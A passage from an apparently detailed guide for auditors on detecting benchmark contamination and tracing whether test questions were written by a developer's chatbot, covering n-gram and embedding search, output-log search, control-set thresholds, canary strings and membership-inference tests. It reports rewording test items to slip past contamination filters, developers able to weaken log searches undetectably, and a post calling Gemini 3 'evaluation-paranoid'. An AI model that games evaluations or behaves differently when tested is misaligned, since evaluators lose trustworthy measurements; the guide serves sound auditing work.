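| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
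| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In DCLM-baseline, seven of the 24 benchmarks had more than 15% dirty items and the other 17 had less than 4%. *Humanity's Last Exam*, LiveCodeBench, HellaSwag and WinoGrande had no dirty items in any of the four collections. The 10% for AIME 2024 is only three problems out of 30.

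A count of zero dirty items can depend on the cut-off. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of its 1,000 items were suspicious. The count also depends on which sample of the web is searched. The share of dirty items in SQuAD rose from 2.7% in one crawl to 33.0% in the next, so an item missing from one crawl may well be in another.

These figures are shares of test items, while developers often report shares of training documents, which look far smaller. *K2-Horizon* reports matches in no more than 0.026% of any dataset's documents, yet the team still removed over 66,000 documents that matched items from MMLU. An auditor needs the share of test items because she wants to know how much of her test is affected.

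Infini-gram mini finds only exact matches, so changing even one letter from lowercase to uppercase prevents it from matching any string that contains that letter. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also finds matches in which words have been replaced with similar ones, added or dropped. It searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds in 95% of cases, but its index took 21.6 terabytes of storage, slightly more than Infini-gram mini needed for a much larger body of text.

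### Searching what the developer's models wrote

To search text that the developer's models wrote, the auditor uses the same matching procedure on a different collection. Three kinds exist.

The developer's output logs are the most useful text to search, if the company has kept them. Its staff can search them, but an auditor needs the company's permission. For a single audit, a program can index the 500 test items in moments and then read through the log once, as *K2-Horizon*'s developers did with their training data. Indexing the whole log with a tool like Infini-gram mini is worthwhile when many audits will search it. Based on the times for web text, one machine would take about 12 days to index nine terabytes.

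The auditor may not want to show the developer her questions. Decon stores n-grams as hashes, short codes computed from the words. She could give the developer only these hashes, and the developer could compute hashes from its log the same way and look for matches. It would then learn the wording of an n-gram only by finding it in the log or guessing it. Nobody appears to have tried this in an audit, and the developer would still run the search. The auditor can check the search by having the chatbot write a few distinctive paragraphs on a date she records, then seeing whether the search finds them.

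A log contains both user messages and model replies, and the search has to distinguish them. If the question appears in the model's reply, the model may have written it. If a user typed the question and the model's reply agrees with the answer key, the model may have supplied the key. *Silencer* found that wrong answers in the key cause most of the self-bias, so the second kind of match can matter more than the first. It could also be harmless, because the user may have been the auditor running the test through the developer's interface, so she should exclude her own accounts or everything logged after she started testing.

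Searching for answers rarely works, because an answer may be a single letter or number. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore searched only for questions or reading passages.

The second kind is public chat collections, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They contain real conversations between people and chatbots, including OpenAI's, and outsiders can download and search them. Both come from websites that collected conversations for research, so they would not include those of a contractor who used a company's chatbot directly. LMSYS-Chat-1M also dates from 2023, so it contains nothing by current models. Finding a test item in these collections would be informative, but failing to find it is almost no evidence that it didn't come from the developer's models.

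The third kind is synthetic training sets that developers have released, which anyone can also search. *K2-Horizon* lists several from NVIDIA, including about 1.3 trillion tokens of synthetic web text and about 700 billion tokens of questions and answers. Such sets often mix text from several companies' models. *K2-Horizon*'s developers removed the output of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from one NVIDIA set and that of Meta's Llama from another. An auditor who finds a match therefore has to look up which model generated that part, since the company that released the dataset may not have made the model.

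*INFUSER* (2026), a study of models that generate their own training problems, shows that such a check is practical for outsiders. The researchers compared their source documents and development questions with the 2.15 million examples in Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a dataset released with their starting model, and found no near-duplicates. However, a released dataset contains only what the developer chose to publish. An auditor could use it to catch a contractor who copied questions from it, but probably not one who asked a chatbot for new ones.

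### Matches from stock phrases and templates

Two texts can share a run of words without any copying. *MidTool* (2026) used decon to check training data against three tests of how models use software tools, lowering the minimum length to cover short items. Decon flagged fewer than 20 candidates. The researchers read them all and found only false matches, caused by standard wording in software documentation.

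Short questions are especially prone to false matches. One common-sense test asks where you buy vegetables, and Infini-gram mini found the same question in an unrelated list of English sentences. False matches made up 1% to 3.1% of the dirty items in the three collections where the researchers examined them. GPT-4o-mini sorted the false matches from the real ones, so these figures depend on its judgment.

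An auditor can expect more false matches in an output log than in a web crawl. Many users ask chatbots for exam questions, and the replies follow the same templates ("Which of the following statements best describes..."). Models also reuse stock phrases, as Gemini did in the texts it wrote for the translation tests. A short match may therefore show only that the item resembles the model's usual phrasing.

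Chance matches add up quickly under a rule that flags a question for any single match. Five hundred 30-word questions contain 9,000 runs of 13 words. If one run in a thousand is common enough to be in the log by chance, nine runs will match. If those runs fall in different questions, the rule wrongly flags nearly 2% of the test. A rule that requires half of a question's runs to match would flag none of these questions.

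Minimum lengths also help prevent false matches. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a study of models that prove theorems, automatically confirms a match between formal statements only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, it requires the complete problem statement to match and to contain at least 12 substantive words, and leaves looser matches to a human reviewer. Ravaut and colleagues describe a method that counts only the longest shared run, so that several common phrases can't add up to a high score. The auditor can also measure how often false matches occur by running the same search on questions that people wrote on the same subject before chatbots existed, and counting how many of them the log appears to contain.

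### Working out who copied whom

Even if the auditor has removed the false matches and all 18 runs of the nitric acid question appear in one of the chatbot's replies, there are three possible explanations. The chatbot may have written the question, and the contractor may have copied it. Someone may have published the question, and the chatbot may have learned it in training and repeated it to a user. Or the chatbot and the contractor may both have taken it from a third source, such as a safety manual.

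Searches of training data turn up the same ambiguity. Xu, Liu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches in a 2025 crawl to a newer dataset built from GSM8K questions, so the copying went from the test to the web. For AIME 2024, the matching page was the benchmark's own source, a website that publishes the competition's problems.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of how models reason in a language with little training text, reports that 175 of the 450 logic questions in one of its tests shared a 13-word run with the training data. The researchers had drawn questions for both from the same pool, so neither was copied from the other. Their program had checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this pool on the assumption that it was used only for testing. Removing the affected questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

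Creation dates can rule out some of the explanations. The auditor needs the dates of the chatbot's reply, the contractor's first draft, and the earliest public text with the same words.

| What the dates show | What they rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is older than the first draft | The chatbot repeated the contractor's question | The chatbot wrote it, or both took it from an older text |
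| The first draft is older than the reply | The contractor copied that reply | The chatbot repeated the question, or both took it from an older text |
| A public text is older than both | Either of them wrote the question | Both took it from that text, or the contractor got it through the chatbot |

For example, if the chatbot wrote the nitric acid question in a logged reply on 3 March, the contractor's first draft dates from 5 March, and no older text contains the question, the chatbot is the likely author. If the first draft dates from 20 February, the contractor can't have taken the question from that reply. She might have taken it from an earlier one, so the auditor should look for the oldest match in the log.

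Old text collections help with the third date. If the question is in the Pile, it existed by 2020, before any current chatbot. A contractor may still have got it from the chatbot, which had memorised it from a manual. In that case the wording is independent of the developer's model, although the choice of question is not, and the auditor should also ask where the answer key came from. Finding no older text is weaker evidence, because the source may be a printed book or a page the crawl missed.

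Drafts can show which text came first when the dates don't. People usually edit text after copying it, so later drafts share less with the source. If the contractor's first draft shares all 18 runs with the chatbot's reply and the final version shares only five, she probably started from the chatbot's text. If the reply instead matches the final version, including the word she changed in her last edit, the chatbot's text probably derives from hers. One of her spelling mistakes appearing in the reply is even better evidence, because the chatbot is unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

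Both sets of records have weaknesses. The date on a file can change when someone copies it, so the version history of an online document is more reliable than a folder of spreadsheets. The dates in the log come from the developer, which benefits if nobody finds a match. The auditor can check them against the paragraphs she had the chatbot write on a known date. If the contractor can produce no drafts, a match with an earlier reply still shows that the question existed in the developer's records before the contractor delivered it, but it doesn't show that she took it from there.

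## Matching meaning with embeddings

A contractor can defeat a word search by using a program to reword every question. The nitric acid question might become "About 50 ml of nitric acid is on a steel surface, and an uncapped acetone bottle stands next to it. What comes first, ahead of any cleanup?" The two questions test the same thing, but the longest run of words they share is "of nitric acid", so a search for runs of eight words finds no match.

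Embeddings can find such pairs. The auditor runs an embedding model over every test item and every text she wants to compare it with, such as the replies in a developer's log. Each text's embedding, also called its vector, usually has several hundred or several thousand numbers. For each item, a program then looks for the texts whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

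$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so the answer always lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means the same direction. Here is an invented example with only three numbers per vector, each vector having a length of 3:

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the original |
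|---|---|---|
| The original question | (2, 1, 2) | 1 |
| The reworded version | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| A different question about an acid spill | (2, −1, 2) | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| A question about Roman history | (1, 2, −2) | 0 |

The Roman history item is easy to rule out, but the reworded copy scores only slightly higher than a different question on the same topic. Cosine similarity is therefore usually used only to make a shortlist, and a person or an LLM then reads each pair and decides whether both are the same item. In an audit, the incidental details are the best guide. Two people writing independently about acid spills may well test the same rule, but they are unlikely to both choose fifty millilitres, a steel bench and an open bottle of acetone.

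### Reworded questions that pass a word filter

Developers first needed this method for their training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a strong language model to reword the items of three public tests repeatedly until an n-gram filter no longer flagged them. They trained small models on the reworded items. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama, a related model for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. The Llama models went through the MMLU items 16 times, so an accidental leak would probably have a much smaller effect.

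The researchers also compared ways of catching the reworded items, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. They measured performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed copies and false alarms. Searching for matching 10-word sequences scored 0 in every case because the researchers had chosen wordings that passed such a filter. One embedding model scored 0.985 in algebra and sociology and 0.805 in US history, but at most 0.179 on items translated into Chinese. A multilingual embedding model caught the translations but scored only 0.111 on the English rewordings in US history. Embedding search followed by a check with GPT-4 scored at least 0.94 in every case.

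The same two-step search also found copies that nobody had planted. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 items (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises and answers written by an older OpenAI model. A contractor who asks a chatbot for new questions may therefore receive reworded public ones, so a test item that matches a public question in meaning could still have been written by the chatbot.

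### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

The largest recent search of this kind used Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, embedded all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes. For two programming tests, they took the closest 0.1% of texts for each item and sent up to 100 of these per dataset to Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each duplicated the item. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked those it marked as duplicates.

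Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. For two reasoning tests, the researchers themselves inspected the closest matches. They found no duplicates of items from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found few reworded copies but exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items. The Olmo team has since dealt with the exact copies.

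These results depended on looking well past the nearest neighbour. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while about three quarters had one among their closest 100. Word filters would have missed most of the duplicates. GPT-3's rule, which flags any shared run of 13 words, removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates. Seven published filters and standard baselines together removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

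Most of these pairs, however, would not be evidence of copying in an audit. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. When they had an LLM sort the confirmed pairs, it classified 63.2% of those for CodeForces and 42.9% of those for MBPP as different problems with the same underlying solution, and only 25.2% and 21.5% as near-verbatim copies or rewordings in the same language. Their definition suits a study of what a model can learn from its training data, but an auditor tracing where a question came from needs a narrower one and has to write it into the instructions for whoever judges the pairs.

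The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each test and measured its accuracy on both halves.

| Test and training text | Before (%) | Duplicated half (%) | Other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, same logic with a new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, new Python solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
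| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

Training on duplicates of half the MuSR murder mysteries improved performance just as much on the half the model had never seen. Training on texts that were close in embedding space but not duplicates didn't improve the MuSR or MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%, so a shared topic alone doesn't explain the gains. The MBPP and ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret than those for MuSR, because Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates of every MBPP problem and about half of ZebraLogic.

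A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplicates. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test item. At that rate, they mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, so that duplicates made up 5% of the total. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate is also high for a harder test, since the search found far fewer duplicates per problem for CodeForces than for MBPP.

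Deleting the matched items may therefore not correct an audit score. Suppose a search shows that 200 of the 500 laboratory questions came from the developer's chatbot, and the auditor rescores the model on the other 300. If the developer also trained the audited model on that chatbot's output, its training data may have included questions very similar to the 200, and its score on the 300 could be too high as well.

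### A developer's pipeline in 2026

Current pipelines run a word search and an embedding search side by side. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe one that Xpeng's robotics team used for a small model meant to run inside robots and cars. For the pretraining data, they search for runs of five words, and weight each run so that rare ones count for more. The score combines the overlap of the question with that of the answer:

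$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{question overlap} + 0.25 \times \text{answer overlap}$$

They treat an item as contaminated if the score reaches 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5, and settle borderline cases by hand or with test-specific rules. If a document matches 70% of a question and 60% of its answer, the score is 0.675, below the 0.8 threshold, but the item still counts as contaminated because of the answer overlap. A similar rule would help an auditor trace an answer key, provided the answers are longer than a letter or a number.

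For the fine-tuning data, the team compares each instruction with each test question by cosine similarity. An LLM judges every pair that scores above 0.8, and a person then inspects the pair. They count a pair as a match only if both items have the same meaning and test the same thing, and they exclude related examples that someone wrote independently. This definition is close to the one an auditor needs. They don't report an embedding search of the pretraining data, so a reworded item could have slipped through there.

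Removing the flagged items changed the model's scores on eight tests by between −1.7 and +2.3 points, so Yang, Jiao and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. The MuSR experiments make that conclusion less certain. If training on some items also raises scores on the rest, the scores before and after removal can both be too high even when they are almost equal.

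The description of the pipeline doesn't name the LLM that judges the pairs, which an auditor would want to know. If the judge comes from the audited developer, the developer's own model determines whether the developer's text is in the test. Yang, Chiang and colleagues did something similar when they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to examine CodeAlpaca, which another OpenAI model had written. Judging whether two questions are the same is a narrower task than grading an essay, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 got it wrong. But other companies' models can do the job, so the auditor has no reason to take the risk. Sending the pairs through the developer's interface would also reveal the test to the developer.

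Whichever model the auditor uses, she should label some pairs by hand and compare its answers with hers. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with 190 pairs. Their judge recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and mislabelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. It did worse when the test item was a special case of a longer problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. They also trained two open models to imitate the judge, and each agreed with it on more than 95% of pairs it hadn't seen. An auditor could run a model like these on her own computer, without sending the pairs to anyone else. One is built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the other on Alibaba's Qwen3, so she would still have to pick the one unrelated to the company under audit.

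### Searching the output log for paraphrases

The same search works on a record of what a developer's models wrote. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that every company offering a language model should store its output and let others check texts against it. They had teachers and student essays in mind, not audits. The score of a text $y'$ is its similarity to the closest of the $N$ stored outputs, and the company flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold $T$:

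$$\text{score}(y') = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \cos(y', y_i) > T$$

One test of the idea used two databases of 15 million model-written passages each, one in the style of Wikipedia and one in the style of old books. A model trained to paraphrase rewrote 2,000 passages, and each rewrite was used to search for its original. With the threshold set so that 1% of human-written passages were wrongly flagged, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. With one million passages in the database, it found 98.3% and 90.0%.

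These figures come from BM25, the better of the two search methods. BM25 is a ranking formula from ordinary search engines that counts shared words in any order and gives rare words more weight. In a smaller trial with heavily paraphrased answers from GPT-2, BM25 found 95.2% and the embedding model 75.4%. BM25 probably did well because a paraphrase keeps most names and technical terms. However someone rewords the nitric acid question, "nitric" and "acetone" will usually remain. Embedding models have improved since 2023, so the ranking may have changed, but BM25 takes little enough compute to run alongside them.

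Test questions are hard for either method because they are short. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of paraphrased passages when given only 20 words, and its accuracy levelled off at around 50 words. The nitric acid question has 30. The auditor can lengthen the text by adding the answer options and the explanation, if there is one. Repeated paraphrasing also reduces accuracy. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a test in which five rounds cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%. It does not establish whether the searches missed text with the same meaning or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning.

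The computation required is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would fill about 5 terabytes a month, and that one BM25 search of a month's output would take 130 seconds on a laptop. At that rate, searching for a test of 500 questions would take about 18 hours. Embedding the log takes more computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 chips to embed their 260 gigabytes, so about ten such chips running continuously could embed 5 terabytes a month.

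The log also has to go back to when the test was written, which may be months before anyone audits with it. In 2023, OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even if the user had opted out of having them stored. If a contractor used the chatbot to write the test and that conversation has since been deleted, a search of the log won't find it.

### Setting the threshold with a control set

In a large enough log, every question has a close neighbour. Suppose the chance that an unrelated reply exceeds the threshold for a given question is one in 100 million, and treat the replies as independent. The chance that at least one of $N$ replies exceeds it is

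$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^N$$

With 15 million replies, the chance of a false match is 14%. With a billion, it is above 99.99%, so the search flags practically every question, whoever wrote it. Krishna and colleagues call such matches semantic collisions and expect them to be rare for long texts, which differ from one another in more ways. Collisions are more likely for a one-sentence exam question on a popular topic, because it has fewer ways to differ from other texts.

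A similarity threshold from another study is of little use. In the Olmo 3 data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. Those figures apply to one embedding model, one body of text and a broad definition of a duplicate. The right threshold can differ even between subjects. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded questions in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. Krishna and colleagues conclude that one has to estimate the threshold from the log and the kind of text in question.

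An auditor can set the threshold using a control set of questions that she knows did not come from the chatbot. She fixes a closing date for the log. After that date, she has people write questions that match the test items in topic, format and length, without using a chatbot or seeing the test. No reply in the log can be the source of these questions or a copy of them, so any close match is a coincidence or comes from a shared source, such as a textbook. Questions written before chatbots existed are easier to get, but users may have pasted them into the chatbot, or the model may have learned them in training. Those genuine matches would push the threshold too high.

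Suppose an auditor has 300 control questions. She finds each one's highest similarity to anything in the log and sets the threshold so that only three of them, or 1%, exceed it. A 500-question test that people wrote should then produce about five flags. The 1% is a rough estimate because it is based on only three questions, so anything from 1 to 14 flags would be unremarkable. If the search flags 60 questions, coincidence can't explain most of them, but she can't be sure about any single one until somebody has read it alongside its match in the log.

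The control set measures only false alarms. To measure misses, she needs questions that did come from the chatbot. Before the closing date, she has the chatbot write 50 questions on the same topics and asks people to reword them about as much as a contractor might. If the search finds 35 of the 50, it catches 70% of such questions. From the 60 flags, she can then estimate that about 80 of the 500 questions came from the chatbot, since 70% of 80 is 56 and the other 420 would add about four false alarms. This estimate assumes that the contractor edited the chatbot's questions about as heavily as the people who reworded the 50.

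She can further reduce coincidental matches by searching only the period when the contractor was working. Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest that teachers could limit a search to the weeks of an assignment. They also suggest searching the training data for any text that matches the log, because the model probably memorised and repeated text that appears in both.

### Privacy and searches by the developer

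The log contains other people's conversations, some about their health or their employers. Krishna and colleagues would limit the search to trusted users, cap the number of queries and return only a yes or a no. But an auditor has to read the matching text to judge whether it is the same question. The developer could let her read the matches on its premises, with names removed, or both sides could appoint someone to read them for her.

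The auditor also wants to keep her questions secret. For an exact search, she could give the developer hashes that conceal their wording. A search by meaning needs the questions themselves or their embeddings, and an embedding necessarily reveals much of what a question is about. She should therefore test the model before running the search, and assume that the developer knows the questions from then on.

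The greater weakness is that the developer usually runs the search and is better off if it finds nothing. Without lying, it could get that result by choosing a poor embedding model, setting the threshold too high, or leaving out the logs of one product. The auditor can make this harder by mixing the test items, the control questions and the reworded chatbot questions in random order, and asking for the highest similarity of each instead of a list of matches. The developer then can't easily tell which scores would embarrass it, and the auditor can set the threshold herself. If the reworded chatbot questions score no higher than the control questions, the search isn't working, and low scores for the test items don't show that they are absent from the logs.

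None of the studies above tested this arrangement. The reworded questions check only the parts of the log that contain their originals. If the auditor had the chatbot write all 50 originals through its website, the check would not reveal that the developer had left out everything customers generated through the API. She should spread the originals over the products the contractor could have used and, if she can start early enough, over the months when the contractor was writing. She should also create them from ordinary accounts, so that the developer can't recognise them by their origin.

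## Canary strings and other tests put to the model itself

If the developer won't search its logs or training data, the auditor can still test the model directly. Researchers built several tests to detect contamination by checking a model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to words, for signs that it trained on a particular text. These tests are much less useful for finding out whether the developer's chatbot wrote the evaluation data, because many of them give similar results for text a model wrote and text it trained on.

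### A random string in the test files

A canary string is a unique random string that test makers put into their files. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online post, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests from 2022. Its makers wanted the same hexadecimal string to appear in every task and in any discussion of the tests. A standard random identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows $16^{32}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, different strings, so nobody will type the right one by accident. A developer can therefore delete every document that contains the string without knowing any of the test questions. Many later benchmarks built their own strings around BIG-bench's so that existing filters would remove those benchmarks too.

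The auditor can also use the string to test a finished model. She asks the model for the string, or supplies the first half and lets the model complete it. If 16 digits are missing, the chance of guessing them correctly is about 1 in $10^{19}$. She has to turn off web search first, or the model may look the string up.

If she can see token probabilities, she can also detect a memory too weak for the model to recite. She generates $m$ random strings in the same format and compares the probability the model assigns to each with that of the true string. If $b$ of them are at least as probable as the true one,

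$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

If a model assigns the true string a higher probability than each of 999 random strings, p = 0.001. This calculation is sound because, if the model has never seen the true string, that string is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. The random strings are better controls than most other tests of a model have.

### Which models know the BIG-bench string

Filtering has often failed. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 reproduce the canary string. It also cites a trial in which the GPT-4 base model recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks.

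*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from around the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, found that this model also reliably outputs the string. The post concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. A follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 outputs the string as well.

The explanation in Google's case is that the company doesn't filter on canary strings, which Dave Orr, who works on AI at Google, confirmed. It searches for the contents of the tests instead, according to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model that favors using both methods. The follow-up post calls Google's approach weaker because it can miss benchmarks that nobody thought to list and transcripts of models working through test problems. A reply beneath the post, from someone claiming direct knowledge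 of Gemini, calls the approach stronger because it can catch a test question on a page that has no canary string, though the reply's writer would also use both. Using both seems right, because each method can catch material that the other misses.

Anthropic's case is harder to explain, because the company does filter on the string. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic describes three filters. They remove documents that contain five or more exact question-answer pairs from a test, share more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a test, or contain either of two canary strings. The model may have learned the string from a copy split by a line break, or from data that skipped the filter, but no public information establishes how.

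The system card also describes contamination that got through. On an AIME problem that asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, Claude Opus 4.5 arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but then wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic investigated and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers in the training data. It now suggests that people who run public tests attach canary strings to the models' responses as well.

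### What the string can and can't prove

A model that reproduces the string has seen text that contains it. That text needn't include any test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluations. It also needn't come from BIG-bench, because many other benchmarks include BIG-bench's string. The recalled code is much better evidence than the string that GPT-4 trained on test material. If a model can't reproduce the string, that proves little, because it may have trained on copies of the questions without the string or seen the string too rarely to remember it.

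A canary string is nearly useless for tracing who wrote a test. A contractor who asks a chatbot for new questions, or has it reword old ones, gets text without one. A chatbot that knows the BIG-bench string could also write it into a new file, so finding it in the contractor's spreadsheet wouldn't prove that the questions came from an old benchmark.

The questions a chatbot writes may carry traces of a test it trained on, even if they don't contain the canary string. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) planted whole passages as canaries, repeating each 12 times in a model's training data, and then looked for their influence in text the model generated. In the examples it examined, the influence showed up as a slight change in which words occurred together, rather than as a long copied passage.

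The auditor can still use canary strings to protect her own test. She can put a different string in each copy of the file. If a later model reproduces the string from the copy she ran through the developer's interface, she knows that copy leaked.

### Perplexity and Min-K%

Most tests have no canary string, so researchers also look for signs of familiarity in the probabilities a model gives to the test's own words. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

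$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the model's loss on the text. Text that is easy to predict has a low loss and low perplexity, and training on a text makes it easier to predict.

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely words, which become more likely once the model has trained on it. Suppose a ten-token text has six tokens with probability 1/2, two with 1/4 and two with 1/32. Its perplexity is 4. If training raises the two least likely tokens to 1/8, perplexity falls only to about 3, but the probability of each token used by Min-20% quadruples.

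Plain, repetitive text also scores as familiar on both measures, so some tests add a correction. The reference test compares the model's loss with that of another model, and the zlib test divides the loss by the text's compressed size. Min-K%++ adjusts each token's score for how predictable the model finds that position in general.

Evidence on how well these tests work is mixed. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. They estimated that no amount of training on clean text would bring the loss on MATH below 3.594. With one copy of the test in the data, almost all the models got below that figure. Their scores barely moved with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply at around 100, so the loss revealed contamination at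 levels too low to have much effect on the scores.

When the researchers reworded the problems, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones. An auditor can also reword the problems, and a sharp drop in the model's score would suggest that it had memorised the wording. If the score doesn't drop, the model may still be contaminated, because larger models can learn more from a duplicate than its wording, as the experiments with Olmo 3 showed.

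Other researchers find almost no signal. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites an evaluation of models with up to 12 billion parameters in which such tests did barely better than chance on pretraining data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used two model families with public training data and could therefore count exactly how often a sentence appeared in it. At ordinary levels of repetition, five models showed at most a faint trace of having been trained on the sentence. They preferred its original wording, but no more strongly after a hundred copies than after one, so Nik Khah concludes that the preference came from the author's choice of words and not from memorization.

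Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that exposure is easier to see with competition mathematics because it stands out from ordinary web text. They also measured the loss on 5,000 problems together, which probably matters because a weak signal is much easier to detect across a whole dataset than in one sentence. An auditor should likewise test all 500 questions as a set.

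### "Trained on this" or "wrote this"

A chatbot writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have a low loss even if it has never trained on that text. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured how badly this distorts the tests' results. They first ran five tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model with public training data, to distinguish Wikipedia text it had trained on from Wikipedia text it hadn't. They then replaced the second group with passages that models wrote after seeing the first 30 tokens of each original.

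The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher "trained on this" score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Who wrote the text outside the training data | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo itself | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
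| Llama 2 | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

Min-K%++ ranked GPT-Neo's own passages above its real training data almost every time (AUC 0.024). An auditor who ran this test on questions the audited model had written would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on them. Text from other developers' models caused the same error, so a low loss doesn't identify the writer either. The error was weaker on scientific papers, where the loss test's AUC stayed above 0.5 against passages by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

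The zlib test is probably reacting to authorship too, although it looks like the exception. Its AUC rises from 0.623 to 0.958 when Llama 2 replaces the human writers, which shouldn't happen if the test measured only training exposure. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Model-written text compresses better than human text, so both its loss and its compressed size are small, and dividing one by the other removes much of the difference between the two kinds of text. The zlib test may therefore avoid Min-K%'s error but make the opposite one, classifying model-written text as unseen when it was in the training data.

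Koike and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the best test for authorship and the best test for training exposure are the same. Let $P_M(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ under the model and $P_Q(x)$ its probability as human writing. Both tests use the ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

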